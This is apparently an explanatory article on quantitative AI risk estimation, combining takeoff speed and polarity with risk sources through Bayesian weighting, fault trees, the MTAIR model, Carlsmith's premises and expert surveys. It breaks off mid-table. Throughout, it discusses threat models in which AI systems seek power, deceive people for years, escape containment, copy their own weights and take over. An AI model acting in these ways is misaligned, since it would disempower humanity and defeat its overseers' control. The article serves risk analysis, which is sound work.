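# Combining takeoff scenarios with AI risk sources in quantitative estimates

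## How takeoff probabilities and risk sources are combined

Researchers who estimate the danger from advanced AI usually start with the probability that it causes a catastrophe by some date. Some then estimate how much of that probability comes from AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, how much from people who use AI to do harm, and how much from accidents or competition between AI developers. The breakdown affects what people work on, since training an AI system to be obedient does not stop a terrorist from giving it orders.

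How the risk divides among its causes depends on how AI develops. If one system pulls far ahead of everything else within weeks, its goals matter more than almost anything else. If a dozen comparable systems spread through the world over ten years, there is more time and opportunity for misuse and conflict. Some authors therefore estimate the causes separately for each scenario and then average over the scenarios, which requires a particular set of weights that is usually not the obvious one.

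### Takeoff, polarity and risk sources

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, but authors agree on little else about it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compare two well-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Sarma and colleagues point out that the two definitions can give different answers when systems improve rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys them. Takeoff would then be fast by Bostrom's definition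 but would not yet appear in economic figures.

The cut-offs for takeoff speed vary as much as the measures of it, so a probability of "fast takeoff" means little without its cut-off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures takeoff from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. In Gan's illustrative model, this takes 18 months when three companies race at full speed. That is moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow by the standard of *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), where fast means minutes to a couple of weeks.

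Polarity is the number of powerful actors that remain at the end. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do, whether they cooperate or fight. The terms can also apply to companies and states, since a government with an obedient superintelligence could dominate its rivals just as thoroughly. A lead large enough to allow such dominance is called a decisive strategic advantage. In what follows, a takeoff scenario is a combination of speed and polarity, such as fast and unipolar.

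A risk source is the kind of cause to which an author assigns a catastrophe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, writing mostly from Google DeepMind, work with four:

- Misuse: a user deliberately instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
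- Mistakes, which other authors call accidents: the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to a single one of them would have prevented it.

"Catastrophe" also needs a definition. Some authors mean existential catastrophe, which is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others use a threshold number of deaths. The arithmetic works with any definition, as long as it stays the same throughout.

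### Why the shares differ between scenarios

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a thought experiment in which each new artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. In a unipolar outcome, there is a 90% chance that the only superintelligence does not share them. In a multipolar outcome with many such systems, about a tenth are on humanity's side, and people may also keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. However, multipolar outcomes could also bring long wars between AI systems, with humans as civilian casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer overall.

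That verdict is open to doubt because it assumes that each system's values are independent of the others'. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, it could be that none of the systems are aligned, rather than a tenth of them. But a reader can reject the verdict and still accept that disempowerment by a misaligned system makes up a larger share of the risk in unipolar scenarios, and conflict a larger share in multipolar ones.

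Takeoff speed affects risk mainly through the time it leaves for safety research. In Gan's model, danger accrues with each month that a system of a given ability is in use and with each step up in ability. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger and builds up with calendar time. A year of research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later level of ability to about 36% of what it would have been. The model gives a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and 4.1% under a common rule that stretches takeoff to 69 months.

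These figures illustrate a mechanism. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer it as an estimate. A slower takeoff is not always safer in the model, because it also adds months of exposure to dangerous systems. If nobody learned anything from safety research, that added exposure would be the only effect of a slower takeoff.

Gan counts only misalignment risk. If misuse added 5 percentage points at either speed, a figure chosen only for illustration, misalignment would account for 94% of the risk in the 18-month takeoff and 45% in the 69-month one. The shares differ only because the misalignment risk differs.

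### The formula

Let k stand for a takeoff scenario, s for a risk source and C for the event that a catastrophe happens. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. (Published cut-offs do not always manage this. If fast means up to a couple of weeks and slow means months, a takeoff of three weeks has no home.) The share of source s is then

P(s | C) = Σₖ P(k | C) × P(s | k, C)

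The last term, P(s | k, C), is the conditional share: of the catastrophes that happen in scenario k, the fraction that come from source s. The term before it is the scenario weight, the probability of scenario k given that a catastrophe happens. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(k | C) = P(k) × P(C | k) / P(C)

Here P(C) is the total probability of catastrophe, which is the sum of P(k) × P(C | k) over all the scenarios.

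A takeoff forecast gives P(k), the probability of scenario k, but calculating a risk share requires P(k | C), the probability of k among only the futures that go wrong. The two differ because dangerous scenarios make up a larger fraction of those futures than of all futures. Similarly, motorcycles make up a small part of traffic but a much larger part of fatal crashes, so measuring what kills people on the roads requires weighting vehicles by deaths rather than by miles driven.

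The gap between the two sets of weights depends on how much P(C | k) varies, and forecasters think it does vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI still a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if progress is rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These scenarios describe progress by a date rather than takeoff itself, but they enter the formula in the same place. Someone who considered only these two scenarios and thought them equally likely would have to put 83% of the weight on the rapid one, given a catastrophe.

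### A worked example

Take two scenarios with invented numbers, and suppose for simplicity that every catastrophe comes from either misalignment or misuse.

| Scenario | Probability | Catastrophe risk in it | Probability of scenario and catastrophe | Weight given catastrophe | Misalignment share in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 30% | 40% | 12% | 63% | 80% |
| Slow takeoff | 70% | 10% | 7% | 37% | 40% |

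The total risk of catastrophe is 12% + 7% = 19%. Fast takeoff accounts for 12 of those 19 points, so its weight is 63%, about twice its forecast probability. The misalignment share is 0.63 × 80% + 0.37 × 40%, or about 65%.

Weighting by the takeoff forecast alone gives 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 40% = 52%. This makes misalignment and misuse look nearly equal, although misalignment causes almost twice as many catastrophes as misuse on the correct figure.

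The correct share minus the forecast-weighted share equals the covariance, across scenarios, between catastrophe risk and the source's conditional share, divided by P(C). In the example, this error is 0.0252 / 0.19, or 13 percentage points. The shortcut therefore gives the correct share when every scenario is equally dangerous or when the source has the same share in all of them. Otherwise, it understates the share of whichever source dominates the more dangerous scenarios.

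Two people can therefore agree on the takeoff forecast and on every conditional share, yet reach different answers because they disagree about the catastrophe risk under each takeoff speed. If the risk under fast takeoff were 20% instead of 40%, the misalignment share would drop from 65% to 58%, with the table's other inputs unchanged. With enough weight on slow takeoff, misuse accounts for a larger share than misalignment. The break-even weight is the one at which the two shares are equal.

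### From two scenarios to four

Polarity splits each row in two. The probability of a cell is the probability of its speed times the probability of its polarity given that speed. In the numbers below, which are also invented, a fast takeoff has a 75% chance of ending unipolar and a slow takeoff has a 25% chance. Merging the cells at each speed gives the same risks and shares as the two-row table.

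| Scenario | Probability | Catastrophe risk in it | Weight given catastrophe | Misalignment share in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, unipolar | 22.5% | 48% | 57% | 85% |
| Fast, multipolar | 7.5% | 16% | 6% | 35% |
| Slow, unipolar | 17.5% | 16% | 15% | 70% |
| Slow, multipolar | 52.5% | 8% | 22% | 20% |

The finer division cannot change the misalignment share, which is still 65%, but it shows where that share comes from. The fast, unipolar cell has less than a quarter of the forecast probability but accounts for more than half of the probability of catastrophe. Unipolar outcomes together make up 40% of the forecast probability and 72% of the probability of catastrophe.

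The forecast-weighted figure, by contrast, falls from 52% with two rows to 44.5% with four, and misuse now appears to lead, even though the beliefs behind both tables are the same. The shortcut's answer depends on how finely the author divides the scenarios, which is a good reason to distrust it even where the error looks small.

Calculating the probabilities of the four cells also requires the probability of a unipolar or multipolar outcome given each takeoff speed. Multiplying the 30% chance of fast takeoff by the 40% overall chance of a unipolar outcome would give the fast, unipolar cell a probability of 12%, about half the correct value.

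How closely speed and polarity are linked is a matter of dispute. In the simplest model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first AGI attacks its potential rivals as soon as it can, and the outcome is unipolar if the attack comes before the second AGI has its defence ready. They define takeoff as running from an AGI's creation until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can mount an attack or a defence, and they assume it takes the same time, TT, for both systems. Then:

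- The earliest attack comes at TT + AT, where AT is the time the first system needs to plan and carry it out.
- The earliest defence comes at LT + TT + DT, where LT is how far the second system lags behind and DT is the time it needs to prepare.

Takeoff time (TT) appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. The outcome is therefore unipolar whenever the attack time is shorter than the lag and defence time combined (AT < LT + DT), however long takeoff lasts. With an average lag of 60 units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a unipolar outcome is nearly certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, its probability is about 0.3%.

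The result is narrower than it looks because takeoff speed can still matter through the other quantities. As the two philosophers note, a system that is already superintelligent when takeoff ends can plan an attack sooner. It can also prepare a defence sooner, but if the rival's lag in calendar time stays the same, that lag matters more. This is a reason to expect unipolar outcomes more often after a fast takeoff, but the link depends on assumptions about lag and attack time that an author should state.

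The most complete published use of the method is a 2023 scenario tree that adds competition and alignment to takeoff speed and polarity. More branches require more conditional probabilities, most of which are based on judgement.

### Shares and absolute probabilities

A share is a fraction of the total risk, which differs between scenarios. In the two-row example, misuse accounts for 60% of a 10% total risk under slow takeoff, or 6%, and 20% of a 40% total risk under fast takeoff, or 8%. Someone who works on preventing misuse and reads only the shares would conclude that the work matters less if takeoff is fast, even though a misuse catastrophe is more likely in that scenario.

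The Forecasting Research Institute's survey contains a similar case, which compares AI with all other causes of global catastrophe. The median expert attributes about 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow, so the share from other causes is about 33% in the rapid case and 70% in the slow one. But the probability of a catastrophe from those other causes is about 5% in both. In the rapid case, the medians are 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for an AI-related one, which leaves 5%. In the slow case, an AI risk of 2% makes up 30% of the total, so the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5%. The calculation is rough, since the median of individual experts' ratios need not equal the ratio of the medians, but nothing in it suggests that rapid AI progress makes the other dangers smaller.

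Shares of total risk can also mislead about whether a safety measure works. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though alignment need not do so in principle. A system that reliably does what people ask will also do it for people who ask for terrible things. In the worked example, the probability of a catastrophe is 12.4% from misalignment and 6.6% from misuse. If a new technique halved the misalignment figure to 6.2% but raised the misuse figure to 8%, total risk would fall from 19% to about 14%, while the misuse share would rise from 35% to 56%.

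Most of that jump comes from the fall in misalignment risk. Even if misuse risk had stayed at 6.6%, its share would have risen to 52%. The shares alone therefore don't show whether a technique makes misuse more likely or leaves it unchanged.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the same problem in estimates of recovery. A measure that prevents the milder catastrophes lowers overall risk, but it can also lower the chance of recovering from a catastrophe, given that one happens, because the remaining catastrophes are worse. The paper recommends comparing joint probabilities. For risk sources, that means multiplying each share by P(C) and reporting both numbers.

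### Catastrophes with more than one cause

The shares add up to 100% only if the sources are exclusive, so that no catastrophe counts twice, and exhaustive, so that none goes uncounted. Real taxonomies have trouble meeting these conditions. Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the developer's hands. Overlap matters little for their purpose, which is choosing safeguards, because a developer can apply the safeguards for misuse and misalignment together, but it makes percentages much less reliable because the same catastrophe can count toward two sources.

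Suppose misalignment alone causes 50% of catastrophes, misuse alone causes 35%, and the remaining 15% need both. Counting every catastrophe in which a source plays a part gives 65% for misalignment and 50% for misuse, a total of 115%. For the two shares to sum to 100%, an author has to decide where to count the mixed cases. The split is 65 to 35 if they all go to misalignment and 50 to 50 if they all go to misuse. A separate category for mixed causes avoids this choice but leaves the ranking partly open.

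Structural risks make this harder, because competition often causes harm through the other sources. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition may weaken safeguards, that organisational failures may widen access to dangerous systems, and that misuse may involve autonomous ones. They treat these pathways as neither mutually exclusive nor independent, and decline to combine them into a single probability without explicitly accounting for the overlap. If a company skips safety tests to beat a rival and releases a misaligned system that causes a disaster, an author could count the disaster under misalignment, its immediate cause, or under structural risk, its underlying cause.

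The split between misalignment and structural risk also depends on how the terms are defined. Shah and colleagues would apply "structural" to most harms that arise from interactions among many AI systems serving many different people. Someone with a broader definition of misalignment could have the same beliefs about the future and report a larger share of risk from misalignment.

An "other" category usually makes a list of risk sources exhaustive, and dropping it changes the remaining figures. If misalignment has 45%, misuse 30% and other causes 25%, a reader who leaves out the last category and rescales will report 60% for misalignment and 40% for misuse. Misalignment still ranks first, but its lead has grown from 15 to 20 percentage points without any new evidence.

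The labelling rule also has to be the same in every takeoff scenario, or the average will combine shares that measure different things. The choice of rule probably matters less when a single system takes over within weeks, because there is often one cause to name. In a slow, multipolar takeoff, rivalry, careless deployment and deliberate misuse have years to reinforce one another, so two authors who expect the same events are most likely to report different shares in that scenario.

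## Models that fix the takeoff scenario and models that let it vary

An author can avoid averaging over takeoff scenarios by studying only one. This allows more detail, but the result applies only to that scenario and often covers only one risk source. A model that lets takeoff vary can in principle estimate every term of the formula, but it needs far more numbers.

### A fault tree with one path to catastrophe

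Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear plant could fail. The disaster is at the top, and each layer shows what could bring about the layer above it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. The tree describes a single path:

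1. People build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware.
2. The seed AI improves itself over and over, which is the takeoff.
3. The takeoff produces one or more superintelligences.
4. They gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.
5. They use it to cause a global catastrophe.

Six conditions must hold for this to happen. Self-improvement must be able to lead to superintelligence, someone must build the seed AI, and containment must fail. The designers must fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not develop safe goals on its own, and it must not be deterred from acting on unsafe ones.

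The tree includes takeoff speed under containment. People have no time to intervene in a hard takeoff but plenty in a soft one. Speed also matters for goals, because developers can train an AI towards safe goals during takeoff only if the takeoff is soft. Anyone assigning probabilities in the tree therefore has to assume the same takeoff speed for containment and goals. Multiplying the average chance that containment fails by the average chance that the goals are unsafe would understate the risk, since a hard takeoff makes both more likely.

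Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider the inputs too uncertain. Their description of one gate is also inconsistent, which needs to be resolved before anyone adds probabilities. They write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then explain that the AI must both take off and escape. If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, containment fails 75% of the time with an OR gate and 25% of the time with an AND gate. Only the AND gate fits their definition of containment as any measure that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

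Even with good numbers throughout, the tree could not produce risk shares, because it covers only catastrophes caused by a dominant superintelligence. Calculating a share also requires the probability of every other AI catastrophe, such as a war fought with obedient AI systems or a pandemic that terrorists design with AI.

The tree includes some human malice under its "adversary failure" node, which covers a rogue team member or a competitor who makes the AI's goals unsafe. These cases count only if the AI then dominates humanity, which leaves out most of what other authors call misuse.

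### Misuse ratings for one baseline

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, starts from nearly the opposite assumptions. It covers disasters that come from human decisions about how to use AI and excludes those in which AI systems clearly act against their operators.

The baseline is a world ten to twenty years from now. AI is part of almost every human activity and has replaced many white-collar workers. Regulation lags behind, the leading military powers have vast arsenals of autonomous weapons, and most people expect superintelligence within a decade. Misuse is the main worry in this world because the baseline assumes that AI advances over years, so human organisations remain the main actors, and that AI systems are aligned enough, or limited enough in autonomy, that misalignment does not overshadow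 misuse. Since the baseline already assumes that misuse is a bigger danger than misalignment, the ratings can't be used as evidence for that claim.

Martin rates 13 scenarios out of 10 for plausibility, given the baseline, and for severity, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe.

| Scenario | Group | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Metrics | Decay | Competing companies rush unreliable AI into daily life | 7 | 2 |
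| Monolithic Monopoly | Decay | One reckless AI company becomes too powerful to regulate | 6 | 3 |
| Let Them Eat Cake | Totalitarianism | Automation leaves most people without work or influence | 6 | 4 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | Decay | Terrorists get cheap, highly destructive weapons | 5 | 8 |
| Catalytic Conflict | War | A false alarm from an AI monitoring system leads to nuclear war | 5 | 7 |
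| The 60 Second War | War | The US and China fight with weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| Cascading Collapse | Decay | A computer virus brings down a heavily automated economy | 4 | 4 |
| Silent Strings | Totalitarianism | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology worldwide | 3 | 5 |
| Heaven on Earth | Decay | Addictive virtual worlds replace real life | 3 | 4 |
| Freedom in Security | Totalitarianism | Democracies make emergency surveillance permanent | 3 | 4 |
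| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | Totalitarianism | A company takes over the world with an obedient superintelligence | 3 | 4 |
| Hell on Earth | Decay | Propaganda spreads ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
| 2084 | Totalitarianism | China gains a large lead in AI and conquers the world | 2 | 6 |

Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat overall and that the terrorism scenario may be comparable. The scores come from intuition and are not probabilities. Martin warns, for example, that the 7 for Misaligned Metrics does not mean the scenario is more than 50% likely.

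Multiplying the two scores anyway puts the terrorism scenario first with 40, followed by the two war scenarios with 36 and 35, which roughly fits Martin's conclusion. But adding up the products in each group gives 116 for decay, 75 for totalitarianism and 71 for war. War drops to last place mainly because it has two scenarios and decay has six. The scenarios also overlap, so a sum would count some futures twice. For example, the attacks in the terrorism scenario could lead democracies to adopt permanent surveillance.

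The ratings would change with takeoff speed. Many of the war and totalitarian scenarios need either a slow takeoff or very fast research and production, because weapons and automated factories take time to build. A fast takeoff with aligned AI would make totalitarianism more worrying, because whoever controlled the AI could take over easily. The Authoritarian Pivotal Act scenario depends on this combination, though Martin thinks it is not very likely. Conquest by China would require a takeoff slow enough for a country to build a large lead but fast enough for the lead to be decisive. Martin describes these effects but does not rate the scenarios again for other speeds, so the overview offers at most a rough ranking of kinds of misuse within one takeoff scenario.

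### Takeoff as a variable in the MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to cover the whole range of takeoff scenarios in one model. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map of the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and software that can take probabilities for them. Each node on the map is a hypothesis, such as whether AI progress will jump suddenly. An arrow from one node to another means that the answer to the first affects the probability of the second.

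Takeoff has four outputs, which *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains:

- **Intelligence explosion:** whether AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes almost vertical.
- **Discontinuity:** whether capabilities jump around human level for some other reason, for example because one missing piece suddenly makes the rest of a system work.
- **Takeoff speed:** how fast the economy grows once human-level AI is a mature technology.
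- **Distribution:** whether many AI systems have comparable power or a few projects hold most of it.

An intelligence explosion makes each doubling of the economy take less time than the last, whereas without one the economy moves to a new, steady growth rate. If the next transition sped up growth as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, the economy might double every few days or weeks. The modellers would then adjust this doubling time for how hard it is to keep improving AI.

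A discontinuity makes concentrated power much more likely, because one project presumably gets there first. Takeoff speed has a weaker, indirect effect. When progress is fast, laggards find it harder to catch up, and leaders gain more from using their discoveries than from selling them. But an intelligence explosion could also speed up every project equally, in which case nobody pulls ahead. The modellers illustrate this with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether power will be concentrated, as Yudkowsky expects, or distributed, as Christiano does. The map can represent both views because it keeps speed and polarity separate.

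*Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence* traces how these outputs affect the risk. A fast or sudden takeoff makes misalignment more likely, because people have less time to notice and correct bad behaviour. The shorter time matters less if developers align the AI in advance.

Fast growth also makes it easier for one project to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the simplest route, the leading project outgrows everyone else until it produces more than half of the world's output. A project that starts with 1% has to grow about 99-fold to match the rest, which takes between six and seven doublings if the others don't grow. That is about seven months if its output doubles every month, and almost seven years if it doubles every year, so a one-year lead would be enough only in the faster case. The modellers add that a project might need much less than half of world output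 if it can manipulate people, as Hitler did in his initial takeover of Germany.

What happens next depends on whether anyone gains such an advantage. If a project does, and its aims are bad enough, the result is what the modellers call catastrophically misaligned high-level machine intelligence. If nobody does, catastrophe can still come through what they call loss of control, which has three forms:

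- **Slow-rolling catastrophe:** many AI systems pursue flawed versions of what people want, until civilisation can't recover.
- **Correlated automation failure:** many misaligned AI systems seek influence and together take power from humans.
- **Extreme Moloch:** AI systems do what people want, but competition between people destroys most of what they value.

"Loss of control" is narrower here than in ordinary use, since it excludes a takeover by a single dominant AI.

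Polarity thus determines which kind of catastrophe is possible, but the categories do not match the usual risk sources. A project includes the people who direct its AI, so catastrophes with a dominant project include both misalignment and deliberate misuse. The first two forms of loss of control involve misalignment, while extreme Moloch is close to structural risk. Calculating the total share of misalignment therefore requires dividing the catastrophes with a dominant project by cause, then adding the first two forms of loss of control.

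The map also had few numbers when the modellers published it. They had tentative ranges for some inputs. For example, "few" remaining breakthroughs meant up to two new paradigms and up to nine smaller advances. They were still planning the probability distribution for growth rates, and some links had only a fixed placeholder value. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a later post in the series, asks readers how the project should collect estimates. The posts on takeoff and failure modes give no probability for any kind of catastrophe.

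The modellers also list several simplifications. They treat outcomes as more clear-cut than they think is justified, ignore possible recovery from a temporary loss of control, and leave out worlds where only some AI systems are aligned. These mixed worlds were also a problem for the project's next model.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2023, members of the project published a model with numbers, but it covered much less ground. They based it on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation. Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. His original probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true, were:

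1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, of roughly a trillion dollars or more (65%).
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power (40%).
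6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. Users of the 2023 model can replace these figures with their own or with those of Carlsmith's reviewers, who disagreed widely. They can also average the result with broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. None of the six probabilities is specific to a takeoff speed or polarity, and their product covers only misalignment.

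Participants in a workshop on the model found that takeoff still affects the answer. They read the third premise as meaning that at least one dangerous system is misaligned. Others may be aligned, so the premise is true in very different worlds. In some, aligned AI is already defending people, or earlier accidents have led to a strong response. In others, a misaligned system appears suddenly and improves too fast for anyone to react, or takeoff is slow but every system is misaligned. To put a number on the fourth or fifth premise, a person has to estimate it in each of these worlds and average the results.

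The numbers below are invented to show how such an average could produce Carlsmith's figures. They cover three of the worlds and are conditional on the first three premises being true.

| World | Probability | Great damage (premise 4) | Probability after great damage | Humanity loses power (premise 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | 20% | 90% | 28% | 80% |
| Slow takeoff, every system misaligned | 30% | 90% | 42% | 40% |
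| Aligned AI already in defence | 50% | 40% | 31% | 4% |

The averages are 65% for premise 4 and 40% for premise 5, which are Carlsmith's numbers. The average for premise 5 has to weight the scenarios by their probabilities given great damage, just as a risk share has to use the scenario weights given a catastrophe. Using the original weights for premise 5 would give 30% instead of 40% and lower the final estimate from 5.1% to 3.9%.

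Readers also cannot update the estimate on new evidence about takeoff using only the six published probabilities. Suppose a forecaster who holds the beliefs in the table doubles the probability of a sudden takeoff to 40% and reduces the other two scenarios' probabilities in proportion. The risk rises from 5.1% to 7.4%. A reader who knows only the published 65% and 40% cannot calculate this increase, because many other sets of beliefs would produce the same two numbers.

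Workshop participants also found that the trillion-dollar threshold poorly fits some kinds of takeover. A system that gains power quietly through manipulation and economic pressure may never cause a separate disaster on that scale. As an alternative, the model's builders suggested merging the last three premises into one question about the chance of takeover by a misaligned system. This suits people who think a takeover could happen in many ways that would be hard to stop. Expectations about takeoff can therefore affect which questions make sense, as well as the answers.

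### A reviewer's objection

Aschenbrenner (2021), one of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought the whole argument depended on particular scenarios. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he wrote that it needed either a sudden jump in AI capabilities, often called "foom", or many AI systems that deceive people for years in a correlated way. Otherwise, he expected a misaligned AI to appear among many other advanced systems that would help people keep it in check. He gave China and Amazon as examples of powerful agents with objectionable goals that competition already restrains. He also thought governments could cut off a dangerous AI's supply of computing power, with missiles if necessary.

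Carlsmith replied that humanity could lose power without a sudden jump or a single dominant AI. Humans compete with one another, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens. Similarly, several misaligned systems could hold each other in check while people fell too far behind to compete with any of them. The systems also wouldn't have to coordinate their deception from the start, since they could all be misaligned because nobody knows how to align them.

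This answers the claim that the argument depends on a sudden jump, but it does not show how likely the slower route is. That likelihood depends on whether people, with whatever AI they can still control, can keep up with the systems they cannot control. Carlsmith thinks most advantages that do not depend on aligned AI are temporary at best, while Aschenbrenner expects them to be enough.

Carlsmith also thinks one AI could plausibly come to dominate the world, so his 40% for the fifth premise covers both routes. Another person could give the same 40% but put nearly all of it on sudden takeovers. Evidence that takeoff will be slow would lower that person's estimate much more than Carlsmith's.

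### Trade-offs between the designs

A model of one takeoff scenario can include detail that a broader model has to leave out. For instance, Barrett and Baum can show that enhancing human abilities would help people keep up with a soft takeoff but not with a hard one, and Martin can ask what a country would need to conquer the world with AI. But a reader who expects a different kind of takeoff can't adjust the results and has to find another model.

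A network like MTAIR's lets readers change the takeoff forecast and see the effect. It also avoids the error of averaging each step separately, because a simulation can pick one takeoff speed at a time and use it at every later step. But such a network needs many inputs. Even if each of the four takeoff outputs had only two possible values, there would be up to 16 combinations. With four kinds of catastrophe, that makes as many as 64 probabilities, and dividing the catastrophes by risk source would require more. The 2023 scenario tree keeps the task manageable by using only four variables.

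Carlsmith's six premises are much easier to fill in, and they make it easy to see which step two people disagree about, but they don't show disagreements about takeoff. Someone could fix this by estimating the fourth and fifth premises separately in each of the three worlds above. This would replace two probabilities with eight, six for the premises and two for the worlds, since the third world's probability follows from the other two. Readers could then substitute their own takeoff forecasts. To get risk shares, they would also need estimates for misuse and structural risk in the same three worlds.

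## Surveys that ask what would cause an AI catastrophe

When a model lacks numbers for some of its branches, its builders can ask experts for them. The survey that comes closest to asking for risk shares is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), conducted in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 (56%) responded.

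### The 2021 expert survey

The respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then give a probability for each of five scenarios and a catch-all:

- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI:** developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems eventually fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
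- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- **War:** humans fight a war that causes the catastrophe, which would not have happened without developments in AI.
- **Misuse:** someone intentionally uses AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in such a war.
- **Other scenarios.**

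The second and third scenarios come from a two-part essay that Paul Christiano published in 2019.

On average, respondents gave 16% to superintelligence, 16% to influence-seeking AI and 18% to easy-to-measure goals. These three takeover scenarios together received about half of the probability, with about 26% for war and misuse and about 25% for other scenarios. But Clarke and colleagues report an average of at least 15% for each named scenario, which would put war and misuse together at 30% or more. The figures probably differ because they asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each average comes from a slightly different group.

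The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for the catch-all, so the medians add up to at most 82.5%. Medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole. For example, the median total for the three takeover scenarios was 50%, although their separate medians add up to no more than 37.5%. An estimate of the share for misalignment should therefore use the total that each person gave.

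Individual answers varied widely. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the six options. The near-equal averages therefore reflect disagreement among respondents, few of whom thought all the scenarios equally likely. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

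Some of the disagreement followed people's jobs, with those in policy leaning towards war and misuse and those in technical work leaning towards alignment failures, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full paper. Where one group gave a scenario roughly 10%, the other gave it roughly 15%. A survey with more policy researchers would probably have found a somewhat larger share for war and misuse.

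The same post puts the median estimate of total risk at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. This range matters because a plain average of the shares of risk attributed to each cause gives every respondent equal weight, however high or low their estimate of total risk. If one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and attributes 80% of it to misalignment, and another puts it at 2% and attributes 20% of it to misalignment, the average of their shares is 50%. But their average forecast is a 26% risk of catastrophe, of which 20.2 percentage points, or 78%, come from misalignment. The 50% figure describes the typical opinion about causes, while the 78% figure is the one to multiply by the group's average estimate of total risk.

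*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also used an unusually broad definition of a catastrophe "due to AI", which covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. In replies to readers, the researchers confirmed that they meant to include a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time, and admitted that the instructions should have made this clear. Such a war doesn't fit the "war" option, which requires developments in AI to have contributed, so respondents who thought of it would have had to put it under "other".

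### How the answer options bundle causes with takeoff

Clarke later co-wrote a comparison of seven takeover scenarios. It classifies them by polarity, speed (here, whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or improve in steps) and alignment (what goals the systems pursue). A 2023 scenario tree uses the same three variables. Each of the survey's takeover options fixes all three at once.

| Option | Risk source | Takeoff speed | Polarity |
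|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Misalignment | Fast | Unipolar |
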